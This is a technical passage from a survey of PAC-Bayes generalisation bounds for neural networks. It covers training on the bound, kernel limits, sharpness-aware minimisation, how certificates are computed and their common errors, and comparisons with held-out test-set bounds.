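4. Add the gradient of the penalty, which is (wⱼ − w0ⱼ)/(λσ²) for wⱼ and (sⱼ/σ² − 1/sⱼ)/λ for sⱼ, and take the step.

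The third item works because all the randomness is in vⱼ, which does not depend on the quantities being learned. To keep sⱼ positive, programmers usually store a number r and compute sⱼ = ln(1 + eʳ). If the objective contains the loss inside a square root, using one sampled loss gives a slightly biased gradient. The bias affects the result of training, but a certificate computed afterwards is still valid.

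The zero-one loss is unsuitable for gradient-based training because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero. Classifiers train instead on the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, replace p with 0.00001 whenever p is smaller, and divide the loss by ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 so that it lies between 0 and 1.

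A wrong prediction means that the correct label has a probability of at most ½, so its loss after the division is at least 0.693/11.5 ≈ 0.06. The error rate can therefore be up to 16.6 times the rescaled loss. A certificate of 0.165 for that loss guarantees nothing about the error rate, because 16.6 × 0.165 is greater than 1, so the learner has to compute a separate certificate for the error rate after training.

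### Weight decay, and what learned variances add

If every sⱼ stays fixed at σ, the KL is ‖w − w0‖²/(2σ²), and its gradient moves the means a fixed fraction of the way back to w0 at each step. This is weight decay, which practitioners usually apply with w0 = 0. Training on the bound with fixed variances therefore differs from ordinary training in that the learner computes the gradient at noisy weights and decays the means towards the prior's centre.

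The weight decay is strong by ordinary standards. With n = 60,000, λ = n and σ = 0.03, its coefficient 1/(λσ²) is 0.0185. Because the loss is divided by 11.5, this corresponds to about 0.21 for the usual cross-entropy, where 0.0005 is a common choice. Consistent with this, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the KL term tends to dominate training and that the posterior often cannot move far from the prior.

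The effect of the noise depends on curvature. Write hⱼ for the second derivative of the training loss with respect to weight j. For small noise,

average loss ≈ loss at w + ½ × (the sum of sⱼ²hⱼ).

With linear predictors and squared loss, the curvature hⱼ did not depend on w, so the noise did not change the ridge solution. In a network the curvature varies with w, so the noise pushes the weights towards flat regions, where the loss changes little when the weights do.

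Minimising over sⱼ as well gives, for hⱼ ≥ 0,

1/sⱼ² = 1/σ² + λhⱼ.

A weight that hardly affects the loss keeps the prior's variance, so its variance adds nothing to the KL. A weight in a sharply curved direction gets less noise. For example, let σ² = 0.001 and λ = 50,000. The standard deviation is 0.032 for a weight with no curvature and 0.0044 for one with hⱼ = 1. For the second weight, the noise and variance terms in the bound, multiplied by 2λ, sum to 50 with a fixed variance and to ln 51 ≈ 3.9 with a learned one. In a network with a million weights, this reduction can determine whether the certificate is vacuous.

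### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

The idea of training networks on the bound predates the hardware that made it practical. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained networks with four hidden units to minimise squared error plus a KL term, which limited the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They trained the network first, then tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose noticeably, and used that distance to set the weight's variance. This method fails in large networks because almost any single weight can move a long way without affecting the error, but moving many weights that far at once raises it.

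Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replaced the one-at-a-time test with gradient descent on the bound. They wanted to explain why networks that can fit random labels still generalise on real ones. They hypothesised that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. A Gaussian could then spread over that volume with a moderate KL divergence.

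Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They first trained each network in the usual way for 20 passes through the data, then started the posterior at the trained weights and ran 200,000 further steps on the square-root bound. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights and optimised its variance, rounding it to a fixed grid at the end. Their training loss was the logistic loss divided by ln 2, which is never below the zero-one loss, so their objective also bounds the error rate, unlike one based on rescaled cross-entropy.

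| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, random network | KL | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

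A fivefold increase in the number of weights raised the KL by only two thirds. Bounds based only on the number of weights are uninformative here because they need at least as many examples as weights. The certificates are still about five to six times the test error of the random network they apply to, and they do not cover the network from the first stage. Dziugaite and Roy report that the first-stage network's weights lie well inside the region where the final posterior puts its mass. This fits their hypothesis but does not prove that ordinary training always finds such regions.

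The random-label row also shows that gradient descent on a bound can stop at a posterior with a much worse bound than the prior, which is available without training. Setting the posterior equal to the prior would have made the KL zero and the bound only slightly above ½. Instead, the training error rose to 11% and the penalty alone stayed at 1.35.

### Training on the bound from the start

Dziugaite and Roy used the bound to improve a posterior around a network that was already trained. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started the posterior at the prior and trained it only by minimising the bound. They compared the square-root bound, the quadratic bound and the bound of Thiemann and colleagues, for which they alternated between updating λ and updating the weights. A fourth objective came from Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues published in 2015. It is the linear objective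 with a freely chosen λ, here 10n.

The task was to recognise all ten MNIST digits from 60,000 images. One network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 600 units, and the other was convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters across the whole image. In the results below, the prior is centred on random initial weights, and each cell gives the certificate followed by the test error of the random network.

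| Objective | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound | 0.330 / 0.141 | 0.228 / 0.087 |
| Quadratic bound | 0.316 / 0.092 | 0.217 / 0.051 |
| Thiemann and colleagues | 0.328 / 0.073 | 0.220 / 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop, λ = 10n | 0.552 / 0.029 | 0.365 / 0.015 |

The best training objective depends on whether the aim is accuracy or a guarantee. The objective with the weakest penalty gives by far the lowest test error and by far the worst certificate. Even among the three real bounds, different objectives give the best certificate and the best test error. Reducing the KL weight in the quadratic objective at least a thousandfold lowered the convolutional network's test error from 0.051 to 0.031 but worsened its certificate from 0.217 to 0.282.

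Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate to choose the prior's width, the learning rate and the other settings, so they needed no validation set. Choosing this way requires a union bound over the settings, but they point out that even 42 million combinations would add at most ln(42 million)/30,000 ≈ 0.0006 to the complexity term K when half the images are kept for computing the bound.

With a prior trained on half of the images, the certificates fell to 0.028 and 0.016. Training on the bound added little in these runs. The fully connected network at the prior's centre already had a test error of 0.0202, and the random network trained with the quadratic bound had the same error.

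### Following the kl bound's own gradient

All three bounds in that comparison are relaxations of the kl bound. In October 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues showed how to train on the kl bound itself. Let a be the empirical risk and b the upper limit, so that kl(a‖b) = K. If a and K change slightly, b has to change so that the equation stays true. Differentiating both sides gives

gradient of b = { [ ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + ln(b/a) ] × gradient of a + gradient of K } / { (1 − a)/(1 − b) − a/b }.

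At each step a computer solves for b numerically and substitutes it into this expression. In the earlier example with a = 0.05, K = 0.0271 and b = 0.117, raising a by 0.001 raises the bound by about 0.0014, and raising K by 0.001 raises it by about 0.0015. Germain and colleagues used a special case for their linear classifiers in 2009, and García-Pérez and colleagues say that later work seems to have overlooked it.

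The second part of the method deals with the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors. During training, the error rate was almost exactly proportional to the rescaled cross-entropy, so the method estimates their ratio m from running averages of both. The gradient formula then uses the error rate for a, the error certificate for b, and m times the cross-entropy gradient for the gradient of a.

The size of this correction can be calculated from the reported numbers. After training on the kl bound for cross-entropy, the network had a cross-entropy of 0.058 and an error rate of 0.207, so m was about 3.6. At that point the cross-entropy bound has the same gradient direction as a linear objective with λ ≈ 1.2n, while the error bound corresponds to λ ≈ 2.7n. Without the correction, training penalises the KL more than twice as heavily as it should if the aim is to certify the error rate.

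The third part is to multiply the KL by a tuned constant. At any given posterior, some constant makes the gradients of two objectives point in the same direction, so a good enough constant should make the choice of bound unimportant. The MNIST certificates for the error rate support this. They are for a fully connected network with 600 units per hidden layer and a prior centred on random weights.

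| Training objective | Uncorrected | Corrected for errors | With a tuned KL constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| kl bound | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

In the first column, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound does better than the kl bound that it relaxes. At the reported cross-entropy of 0.050 and K = 0.065, the refined bound corresponds to λ ≈ 1.1n and the kl bound to λ ≈ 1.3n, so the refined bound penalises the KL more. Its better result must therefore have a different cause from the one García-Pérez and colleagues propose, which is that it gives the KL too little weight and this happens to suit the error rate. In the second column, the difference between the two bounds is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

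The fall from 0.425 to 0.315 also looks less impressive next to older results. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 0.316 for what appears to be the same network, using the quadratic bound with no correction. The new method greatly improves on the new paper's own run of the quadratic objective, but only matches the published one. It does add a reason for the KL constant, which earlier researchers had picked by trial and error.

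### CIFAR-10 and the claim to be first

CIFAR-10 is a harder data set, with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, so random guessing has an error rate of 0.9. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on it with the corrected objectives.

| Layers | Weights | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
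| 4 | 315,722 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 12,266 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

For models larger than these, the bounds were vacuous and the KL was zero, which means the posterior still equalled the prior after training. The number of weights cannot be the whole reason, since a thirtyfold increase at four layers made the result only two percentage points worse. Adding one layer was enough to make two of the three objectives fail. Even the best network is a poor classifier, with an error rate of up to 0.59 on its training images.

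Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, as low as 0.167, using a 15-layer network and a prior trained on 70% of the images. The claim by García-Pérez and colleagues that these bounds are the first is therefore wrong as stated. They set such priors aside because the posterior then barely moves from the prior, but the earlier bounds are valid.

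The claim is also false when restricted to data-free priors. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained a bound of about 0.58 on CIFAR-10 with such a prior. At most, the 2025 results are the first from training a Gaussian posterior on a bound with a data-free prior.

Compression bounds use the early PAC-Bayes result for countable sets of hypotheses. If a program can store the trained network in B bits, a prior that gives shorter descriptions more probability assigns the network at least roughly 2⁻ᴮ, so the KL is at most about B ln 2. On CIFAR-10, each kilobyte adds about 0.11 to K. Lotfi and colleagues compress networks to very small sizes by training within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and coarsely rounding the result. They argue that compression alone can explain much of how networks generalise.

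This approach uses an ordinary loss for training and computes the bound afterwards. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applying a standard compression method to trained networks without changing the training. Their bounds for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, were non-vacuous but far from tight. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size they achieved. The kl bound is consistent with this estimate, since it gives such a network an error rate of at most about 0.32, compared with its test error of 0.30.

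### Unbounded loss and a trainable prior

Clipping the cross-entropy removes the gradient from any example whose correct label has a probability below the minimum. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, found that clipping hurts test performance. Existing bounds for unbounded losses did not help. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, two of them started above 5 and barely decreased during training, while a network with random weights has a test loss of 2.30, which is ln 10.

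Their alternative is a weaker condition on the loss. For a single predictor with loss X on a random example, they require a number κ such that

the average of exp( γ(the mean of X − X) ) ≤ exp( γ²κ )

for all γ between two positive limits, γ₁ and γ₂. Hoeffding's inequality gives κ = 1/8 for losses between 0 and 1. In the linear bound γ is λ/n, and the last term λ/(8n) becomes λκ/n.

The condition concerns only losses far below the mean, and a non-negative loss can't fall below the mean by more than the mean itself. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that κ can be the larger of the variance and the squared mean. If γ is kept away from zero, a much smaller κ often works. The earlier predictor, which loses 1,000,000 on one example in 10,000, has a loss variance of about 100 million, but a κ of 100 is enough for γ ≥ 1. With γ = 1 the extra term is then 100, which equals the true risk that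 the training data would probably miss.

Zhang and colleagues train the prior together with the posterior on the same data, and let κ depend on the prior's parameters. They estimate κ by sampling networks from the prior, which is easier than estimating a similar quantity under a posterior that depends on the data. An optional second stage continues training with settings learned in the first. Across several architectures, they report test accuracy close to that of ordinary training with carefully tuned regularisation, and higher than that of earlier PAC-Bayes training.

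Those results support using the method for training more than they support using it for certificates. One reason is that an estimate of κ can fall below the true value. The other is that, for a whole set of predictors, the condition has the same gap as the sub-gamma condition of Germain and colleagues, because it averages over the prior and a single example together.

### Very wide networks and kernel ridge regression

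The link between PAC-Bayes and ridge regression was exact for linear predictors. It returns for networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a particular scaling of the weights. Each weight then moves so little during training that the output F is practically linear in the movement:

F(x; w) ≈ F(x; w0) + (w − w0) · ∇F(x; w0).

The gradients at the starting point act as fixed features. With squared loss, equal variances and a prior centred on w0, the calculation for linear predictors applies unchanged, so the trained means solve a ridge regression in these features. Let Θ be the matrix of inner products between the gradients of pairs of training examples, and θ(x) the vector of inner products with a new input x. The trained network predicts

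F(x; w0) + θ(x)ᵀ (Θ + αI)⁻¹ (y − F₀), with α = n/(2λσ²),

where F₀ holds the initial outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel ridge regression, and Θ comes from what researchers call the neural tangent kernel. The features depend only on the random initial weights, so the bound avoids the fault of linearising around a trained network.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) were the first of two groups to derive this result, in *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning*. They train one layer of a two-layer network, and their ridge coefficient agrees with the formula above after conversion for their λ and their halved squared loss. However, their result leaves out the initial output F(x; w0), which is not zero in general. They also use the squared error of the average output rather than the average squared error. This makes the loss gradient for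 the variances vanish, which they use to justify holding the variances fixed, but the true average loss contains the noise term, which pushes the variances down. They present the objective as a case of the bound of Thiemann and colleagues with λ = 2n, where that bound is infinite, though smaller values of λ give an objective of the same form.

Clerico and Guedj (2023) give a cleaner derivation in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training*. They track the outputs of networks of any depth throughout training and show that a squared-distance penalty adds one term to the usual equation, which pulls each output back towards its initial value. For random networks, they treat a single hidden layer with unit variances. The noise then amounts to smoothing the activation function, which changes the kernel but not the form of the solution. With λ proportional to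 √n, the linear bound gives a ridge coefficient that also grows like √n, as for linear models.

Their formula shows which labels such a network can learn. Let t be an eigenvalue of Θ/n. Training leaves a fraction (α/n)/(α/n + t) of the initial error along the corresponding eigenvector. With n = 10,000 and λ = √(8n) ≈ 283, α/n is about 0.0018, so about 0.2% of the error remains if t = 1 and 64% remains if t = 0.001. If the labels lie mostly in directions with large eigenvalues, the KL stays bounded as n grows and the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. Clerico and Guedj expect this of reasonable data but do not prove it.

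Squared loss has no upper limit here either. The formula still bounds the error rate, because (1 − yF)² is never below the zero-one loss when y is +1 or −1. A more basic limitation is that the hidden layers of a network in this regime do not learn new features. Networks used in practice do learn features, and for them the equivalence with ridge regression is only an approximation near the initial weights.

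Huang and colleagues also used their kernel-based formula to derive a score that predicts the bound without any training, and used it to choose among 648 combinations of prior, KL weight and initial variance. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the combination with the best score gave a bound of 0.1970, while trying every combination gave a best bound of 0.1969. The search using the score took 1,296 minutes, compared with 55,080 for the full search.

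### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known training method with a PAC-Bayes motivation does not minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a Gaussian posterior around the weights w. They assume that adding noise to w does not lower the true risk, so a bound for the noisy network also covers w. Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost never exceeds a certain length ρ. The average training loss under noise is therefore at most about the largest training loss within distance ρ of w, which gives a bound of the form

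R(w) ≤ (the largest R̂(u) with ‖u − w‖ ≤ ρ) + a penalty that grows with ‖w‖/ρ.

The algorithm departs from the bound in several ways. It approximates the worst point by taking a single step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update w. Each update therefore takes about twice as much computation as usual. Ordinary weight decay replaces the penalty, and the user sets ρ by validation. The algorithm produces one fixed network without a certificate.

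The theorem's own penalty would be too large to give a useful guarantee. With the best prior variance, the KL divergence is about (d/2) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) for d weights. For a million weights, ‖w‖ = 20 and ρ = 0.05, that is about 6 million nats, far more than the number of examples in most data sets.

Replacing the average with the maximum also changes which minima training favours. Suppose the training loss at a minimum w has a curvature of 10 in 100 of a million directions and zero in the rest. Random noise of length 0.05 raises the loss by about 0.000001 on average, but the worst perturbation of that length raises it by 0.0125, about ten thousand times as much. Sharpness-aware minimisation often improves test accuracy, but a bound on the average loss under noise cannot explain why minimising the loss under the worst perturbation helps.

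### Language models

Researchers have mostly used the bound to assess large language models after training. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues extended the compression approach to language models with nearly a billion weights. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) with a uniform distribution over all tokens. With 50,000 tokens and the uniform distribution making up 10% of the mixture, the loss can't exceed ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1. They train in a compact parameterisation so that the model compresses well, but use the usual training loss.

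Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, bound the loss per token with a martingale inequality, which does not require the tokens to be independent. They too apply the bound to models trained in the ordinary way.

At least one exception is in fine-tuning, where a pre-trained model learns a new task from a small data set. *PAC-tuning* (2023), by Guangliang Liu and colleagues, first minimises a PAC-Bayes bound to learn how much noise each weight tolerates, then trains the model with that much noise added to the weights. The pre-trained weights are already close to good ones, so the KL penalty for moving to them is small.

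## Computing the guarantee and comparing it with a held-out test

The learner computes the certificate separately, after training, because the final value of the training objective is rarely the right one to report. That value is usually based on a rescaled cross-entropy instead of errors, relies on a noisy estimate of the average loss, and may come from a relaxed bound.

### From the posterior to a certificate

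For neural networks, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use a procedure that goes back to Langford and Caruana's work of 2001.

1. **Return to the loss of interest.** For a classifier this is normally the zero-one loss, whatever loss the training used.
2. **Estimate the empirical risk.** Draw m weight vectors from Q, run each network on the n examples in the bound, and average the error rates.
3. **Add the sampling error.** The m error rates are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R̂(Q). With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, R̂(Q) is at most kl⁻¹(sampled average, ln(2/δ′)/m).
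4. **Compute the complexity term.** K is [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n, with ln G added to the KL if the learner tried G priors.
5. **Invert the kl bound.** The certificate is kl⁻¹(result of step 3, K). It holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

Step 5 can use an upper limit in place of R̂(Q) because kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument.

One example is the fully connected MNIST network trained on the quadratic bound with a prior centred on random weights, where n = 60,000, m = 150,000, δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01. The reported KL is 0.1383 per example, or about 8,300 nats in total. The reported training error of 0.0951 reproduces the published certificate only if it already includes the correction for sampling error, so the raw average must have been about 0.0926.

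| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the sampled networks | – | 0.0926 |
| With sampling error | kl⁻¹(0.0926, 5.30/150,000) | 0.0951 |
| Complexity term K | 0.1383 + 9.88/60,000 | 0.1385 |
| Certificate | kl⁻¹(0.0951, 0.1385) | 0.315 |

The published value is 0.3155, and it holds with probability at least 0.965.

The search by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues covered seven prior widths, three learning rates and two momentum values. Only the widths change the prior, so G is 7 and the correction adds about 0.00003 to the certificate. The sampling step needs its own correction if the learner samples for all 42 runs and keeps the smallest certificate, because that certificate may be low partly because of lucky draws. Using δ′/42 in place of δ′ corrects for this and raises the certificate by about 0.001. The learner can skip this correction by drawing fresh networks for the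 chosen run alone.

### Common mistakes

Some mistakes make the certificate too low, so that it guarantees nothing. Others leave it valid but higher than it needs to be.

| Mistake | Effect | Certificate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the cross-entropy certificate as an error rate | Too low | 0.203 |
| Using the error of the mean weights for R̂(Q) | Usually too low | about 0.255 |
| Leaving out the sampling error | Too low | 0.312 |
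| Using only the squared distance for the KL when the variances differ | Too low | – |
| Counting the prior's training examples in n | Too low | – |
| Certifying with the quadratic bound used for training | Valid, too high | 0.447 |
| Sampling only 1,000 networks | Valid, too high | 0.357 |

(The second row uses the mean weights' test error, 0.0558, as a stand-in for their training error.)

It is easy to miss that a bound was computed with the wrong n. With a prior trained on half of the images, the same architecture has a published certificate of 0.0279, a training error of 0.0204 and a KL of 0.0010 per example. These figures are consistent with each other if n is 60,000, but only 30,000 images were left for the bound. With n = 30,000, the certificate would be 0.0285 if the reported KL was divided by 30,000, or 0.0316 if it was divided by 60,000. The other MNIST rows with learned priors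 follow the same pattern, which suggests that the calculation counted all the images.

### The network people would actually use

The 0.315 applies to a classifier that draws new weights for every image, which few users would want. That classifier's test error was 0.092, against 0.056 for the network at the mean weights. The gap was wider, at 0.292 against 0.141, in the run on the uncorrected quadratic objective by García-Pérez and colleagues.

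The network with the mean weights is the better one, but it has no guarantee. For linear predictors, convexity or symmetry extended the guarantee to the mean weights, but neither argument applies to a deep network because its output is not linear in its weights. Doubling the certificate gives a bound of 0.63 for a majority vote over all the draws, but this bound does not cover the mean weights either.

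#### Drawing the weights once

One remedy is to draw a single weight vector h from Q, keep it, and bound its own risk. Researchers call this disintegration. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replace the KL by the Rényi divergence. In its simplest version this is

D₂(Q‖P) = ln( the average of (Q/P)² under P ).

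Combined with Maurer's constant, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

kl( R̂(h)‖R(h) ) ≤ [ D₂(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) + ln(8/δ²) ] / n.

The additional logarithm adds only 0.0016 to the right-hand side when n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. Changing the divergence increases it more. For Gaussians with equal variances, D₂ is ‖w − w0‖²/σ², which is twice the KL, so the penalty is still a ridge penalty but doubled. In the earlier comparison of bounds, with n = 1,000, a training error of 0.05 and a KL of 20, the kl bound was 0.117. The bound for a single draw with the same training error is 0.156.

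An earlier single-draw bound, which Omar Rivasplata and colleagues published in 2020, uses ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn h. With equal variances, this term equals the KL plus Gaussian noise whose variance is twice the KL. In the example it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so the bound is about 0.117 for an average draw and 0.127 for a draw one standard deviation worse. Viallard and colleagues expect their own bound to be looser. They prefer it for training, where the noise in the older penalty makes optimisation harder, and they report better results with it. If the aim is only to certify an existing posterior, the older bound looks like the better choice.

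Neither bound holds for all posteriors at once. The proof applies Markov's inequality to the draw from Q as well as to the sample, so the cases where the bound fails depend on Q. The learner must fix its whole algorithm in advance, including any rule for choosing among settings, and then draw once. If it draws twenty weight vectors and keeps the best, it must replace δ with δ/20 in the bound.

#### Going straight to the mean weights

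*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, by Alexandre Lemire Paquin and colleagues, appeared in June 2026 and bounds the risk of the mean weights w directly. It starts from an identity,

R(w) = R̂(w) + [ R(Q) − R̂(Q) ] + Ω, where Ω = [ R(w) − R(Q) ] − [ R̂(w) − R̂(Q) ].

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound controls the bracket in the first equation. Ω measures how much the effect of the noise differs between new data and the training data. If the loss and the network are smooth and the noise is small, both effects are small, and their difference shrinks as n grows. For linear predictors with squared loss, Ω is σ² times the difference between the average of ‖x‖² on the training set and its expected value, so it is zero when all inputs have the same length.

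For linear regression, Lemire Paquin and colleagues get explicit constants with the Huber loss, which in its standard form is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly after that. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with ten inputs each, input vectors of length at most 1, labels between −1 and 1, and a weight vector w of length 1, the maximum allowed. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the true risk of w exceeds its training loss by at most 0.127. Replacing the random predictor by its mean accounts for only 0.014 of this margin. The part of the margin that depends on w is a multiple of ‖w‖², so minimising the bound is ridge regression if no training error exceeds 1 and the solution stays within the allowed length. The ridge coefficient α is about 1,330, which is a strong penalty when the eigenvalues of XᵀX are about 1,000.

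For networks, the theorem contains an absolute constant with no stated value, so it does not give a numerical bound. It also requires a smooth loss. The zero-one loss, which counts errors, is not smooth, so bounding a classifier's error rate requires a smooth loss that is never below it. The theorem's main advantage over margin-based methods is that the loss in the bound can be the one that gradient descent minimises.

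### What a test set gives

The simplest certificate uses a held-out test set instead of a PAC-Bayes bound. We set aside t examples, train on the rest, and count the errors k that the finished network makes on the t examples. The number of errors has a binomial distribution, so a valid upper limit on the true error rate at confidence 1 − δ is the largest rate at which k or fewer errors have probability at least δ. The slightly looser Chernoff version is kl⁻¹(k/t, ln(1/δ)/t), which is the PAC-Bayes kl bound without the KL and ln(2√n) terms.

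With its mean weights, the example network misclassified 558 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, which gives a binomial test bound of 0.060. For the randomised network, the test bound is 0.098, compared with a PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.315. The test bound holds for any network fixed beforehand, however it was trained, and takes one pass through the test images to compute.

The held-out test uses 10,000 labelled images that could have been used for training. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) argue that holding out data sacrifices too much when data are scarce. Their "self-certified" learner trains its prior on part of the data but its posterior on all of it. They compared such learners with ordinary networks, for which they set aside 10% of the data for testing, on four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. They then repeated the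 comparison after randomly deleting up to 98% of each data set.

The two kinds of bound were similar when most of the data were kept, but the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly better once at least 75% had been removed. At the smallest sizes, 92 examples for the Spambase e-mail data and 75 for the Bioresponse data, the test bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 0.2 for Spambase and 0.5 for Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that self-certified learning works in the small-data regime. In contrast, Foong and colleagues had found PAC-Bayes bounds at best comparable to test bounds on artificial one-dimensional problems.

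The comparison depends heavily on the size of the test set. Ten per cent of 92 examples is nine, and even if all nine are classified correctly, the binomial bound on the error is 0.31 at the confidence level Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use. The self-certified learner used between 20% and 50% of the data for its certificate. If the ordinary learner also kept half, 46 correct answers out of 46 would give a bound of 0.07, while the kl bound gives 0.13 for a posterior with no errors and zero KL divergence. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues warn that the result may depend on how much data they reserve, though they saw similar results with 20%.

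The Spambase figure is also surprisingly good. With at most 46 examples in the bound, a certificate below 0.2 requires a training error under 3% even if the KL is zero, but a network trained on most of the full data set had a test error of 7.7%. If the bound had used all 92 examples, a training error of 6.5% would have been enough. The figure also comes from the best of several data splits, and with so few examples the correction for that choice is no longer negligible. Four splits would add 0.03 to K.

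### Fourteen published certificates

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same split. The alternative to training and certifying a posterior is then to stop once the prior is trained, and use the rest of the data as a test set for the prior's mean weights. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, by Antoine Picard-Weibel and colleagues, makes this comparison for fourteen published certificates. The test bound is lower in thirteen of them. A selection:

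| Data set | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test bound for the prior's mean weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Bioresponse | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Electricity | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of the data | 0.167 | 0.156 |

The test bounds are partly hypothetical. For the fully connected MNIST network, Picard-Weibel and colleagues take the error rate of 0.0202 from the 10,000 official test images and assume the same rate on the 30,000 images that would have served as the test set. They also assume 30,000 or 18,000 test images for the CIFAR-10 networks, but splitting the actual 50,000 images leaves 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting these counts raises the CIFAR-10 test bounds by less than 0.001 and changes none of the conclusions.

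The formulas make the result easy to understand. When both bounds use the same examples, the test bound includes ln(1/δ), while the PAC-Bayes bound also includes the KL and ln(2√n). With 30,000 examples, the last term alone is 5.8 nats. To match the 0.0224 for the fully connected MNIST network, the randomised posterior would need a training error of 0.0188 even if its KL were zero. Its training error was 0.0204, slightly above the prior's. On the Electricity data, a certificate of 0.223 requires a training error of about 0.21 or less, compared with 0.221 for the prior's mean weights. The second stage of training seems to have reduced the error there by enough to outweigh the KL it added.

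García-Pérez and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They write that for problems like CIFAR-10, a data-dependent prior makes PAC-Bayes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with added complexity. Two of the paper's three authors, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, also co-wrote the self-certification study. Guedj co-wrote both that study and the critical comparison.

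### Why the prior limits the certificate

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove a theorem about what any such certificate requires. The argument runs as follows.

1. Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior only through its empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, and increase with both. Bounds that use the variance of the losses are an exception.
2. Take any posterior, and spread its mass among predictors with equal empirical risk in the same proportions as the prior does. The average empirical risk stays the same, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence cannot rise.
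3. The best posterior therefore reweights the prior according to empirical risk alone, as the Gibbs posterior does. So the best possible bound depends only on how the prior distributes empirical risk. Two models with the same distribution get the same best bound, however different they are otherwise.
4. Moving prior mass from predictors with high empirical risk to predictors with low risk never makes the best bound worse.
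5. A target G for the bound therefore sets a minimum for the prior mass on good predictors. The most favourable prior with a given mass below a risk r puts that mass at zero risk and the rest exactly at r. If even this prior misses the target, so does every other prior with that mass below r.

The linear bound's minimum over posteriors is at most G only if the prior average of exp(−λR̂(h)), called Z earlier, is at least exp(−λG + λ²/(8n))/δ. This threshold is lowest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ. With G = 0.015, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, Z must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and good predictors must contribute almost all of it. Whatever the value of λ, the theorem requires the prior to put a mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error of at most 1.65%.

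A prior without knowledge of the task may have far less than this amount, even though it looks tiny. Picard-Weibel and colleagues imagine a model that already sorts the digits into 20 pure groups and then labels each group at random. The chance of labelling all 20 groups correctly is 10⁻²⁰, well below the required amount.

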